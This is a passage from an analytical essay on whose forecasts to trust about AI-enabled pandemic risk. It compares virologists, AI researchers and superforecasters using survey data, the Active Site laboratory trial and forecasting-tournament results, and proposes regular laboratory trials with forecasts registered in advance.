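| 50% | 1.3% | 5% | 50% |

The first person's overall forecast is 0.41% and the second's is 0.96%. Although they disagree completely about AI, their forecasts of the risk differ by a factor of only 2.3, whereas the top and bottom quarters of answers in the first survey differ by a factor of at least 200. Most of that larger gap must therefore come from something other than how much AI will help beginners, such as how often people would try to start an epidemic or how easily a virus would spread. AI would matter more for someone whose forecasts rise more steeply than the medians, but the rise would have to be extremely steep to explain a 200-fold difference.

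Parry and colleagues report each profession's forecasts of the trial, but they don't give a separate outbreak risk for the 17 virologists, so it isn't clear how worried the virologists were. They say only that every group's forecast rose with the assumed success rate, so the virologists as a group thought more capable beginners would mean more danger. Virologists were fewer than a quarter of the 77 participants, so the overall median of 0.3% is plausible whether they were the most worried group or the least. The survey's data must include their forecasts, and publishing them separately would take little work. Forecasts from 17 people would be weak evidence about virologists in general, but they would bear directly on whether virologists share the worry.

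### Whom to believe

Virology takes years to learn, so it makes sense to defer to virologists about whether a virus could spread in a certain way. But the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic also depends on how good the models become, how much they help and who would misuse them, and a career in virology provides little training in predicting any of these. Virologists' forecasts of the trial suggest that they can be mistaken even about how well beginners do in a laboratory.

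AI researchers have followed the models' progress much more closely, so some people would rather defer to them. But their forecasts have also been wrong at times, particularly about AI and biology. Epoch AI examined forecasts that 421 people had made about AI in 2025. Most had some experience working on or studying AI, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. But they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did.

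A 30% forecast isn't a bad mistake, since events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. Epoch AI draws the stronger conclusion that the forecasters were wrong to doubt that models could give non-experts meaningful help. OpenAI's rating is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it may have been a precaution. The forecasters were better at predicting exam scores than at predicting what the scores would mean, which matters most for pandemics.

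Better performance on computer tasks is easy to mistake for better performance in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiment with computer-based biology tasks that a general-purpose model can now supply expertise that used to be a natural barrier to potentially hazardous experiments. Novices in that experiment became about four times as accurate. But expecting four times as many novices to succeed in the laboratory would be a larger version of the mistake the trial's planners made.

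Few people know both AI and biology, which limits how much consulting them can help. They also disagree with each other, as Kaelber and Wilke do about AI-designed viruses.

Combining many people's judgements is more promising. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median of everyone's forecasts in the 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, but it doesn't help when everyone is wrong in the same direction. All three groups overestimated how many beginners would finish the Active Site trial, so the combined median was further from the result than the superforecasters' median alone.

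It would probably be better to split the question between two groups and then combine their answers. People who follow AI could forecast what share of beginners will succeed in the next laboratory trial. Biologists and security specialists could then estimate the risk of an outbreak at each possible success rate, as Parry and colleagues' participants did. A trial result would link the two estimates better than an exam score, because the groups are less likely to disagree about what it means. The combined forecast would still leave out trained scientists and states, who would need separate trials.

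Another approach is to trust whoever has forecast well before, regardless of profession. The superforecasters' success with the Active Site trial gives this some support, but they also underrated AI the most. Both results could come from a habit of expecting little to change. That habit is sensible for most questions, and in the 2022 tournament simply predicting no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters. But the habit works badly for a technology improving as fast as AI. Across all the tournament's short-run questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

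People who forecast short-run events well may not forecast catastrophes well. The tournament's organisers found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on questions with known answers and their estimates of long-term risks. The 15 people who forecast the Active Site trial most accurately gave a slightly lower median for the outbreak risk than the whole group, 0.18% against 0.3%. But they still disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.01% to 0.725%.

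Waiting for an epidemic isn't a practical way to find out whose forecast is right. An epidemic would kill people, and each year without one provides little evidence. If one forecaster put the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower forecast by ten to one.

Laboratory trials can test specialists' forecasts much sooner. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti wants similar trials about every six months, with forecasts registered in advance. Participants in Parry and colleagues' second survey have already predicted that the success rate with LLMs will rise only to 11% by 2030. If a trial with current models found 25%, they would have underestimated AI in the laboratory as badly as specialists once underestimated it in exams. Their own earlier answers imply that they should then become about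 twice as worried.
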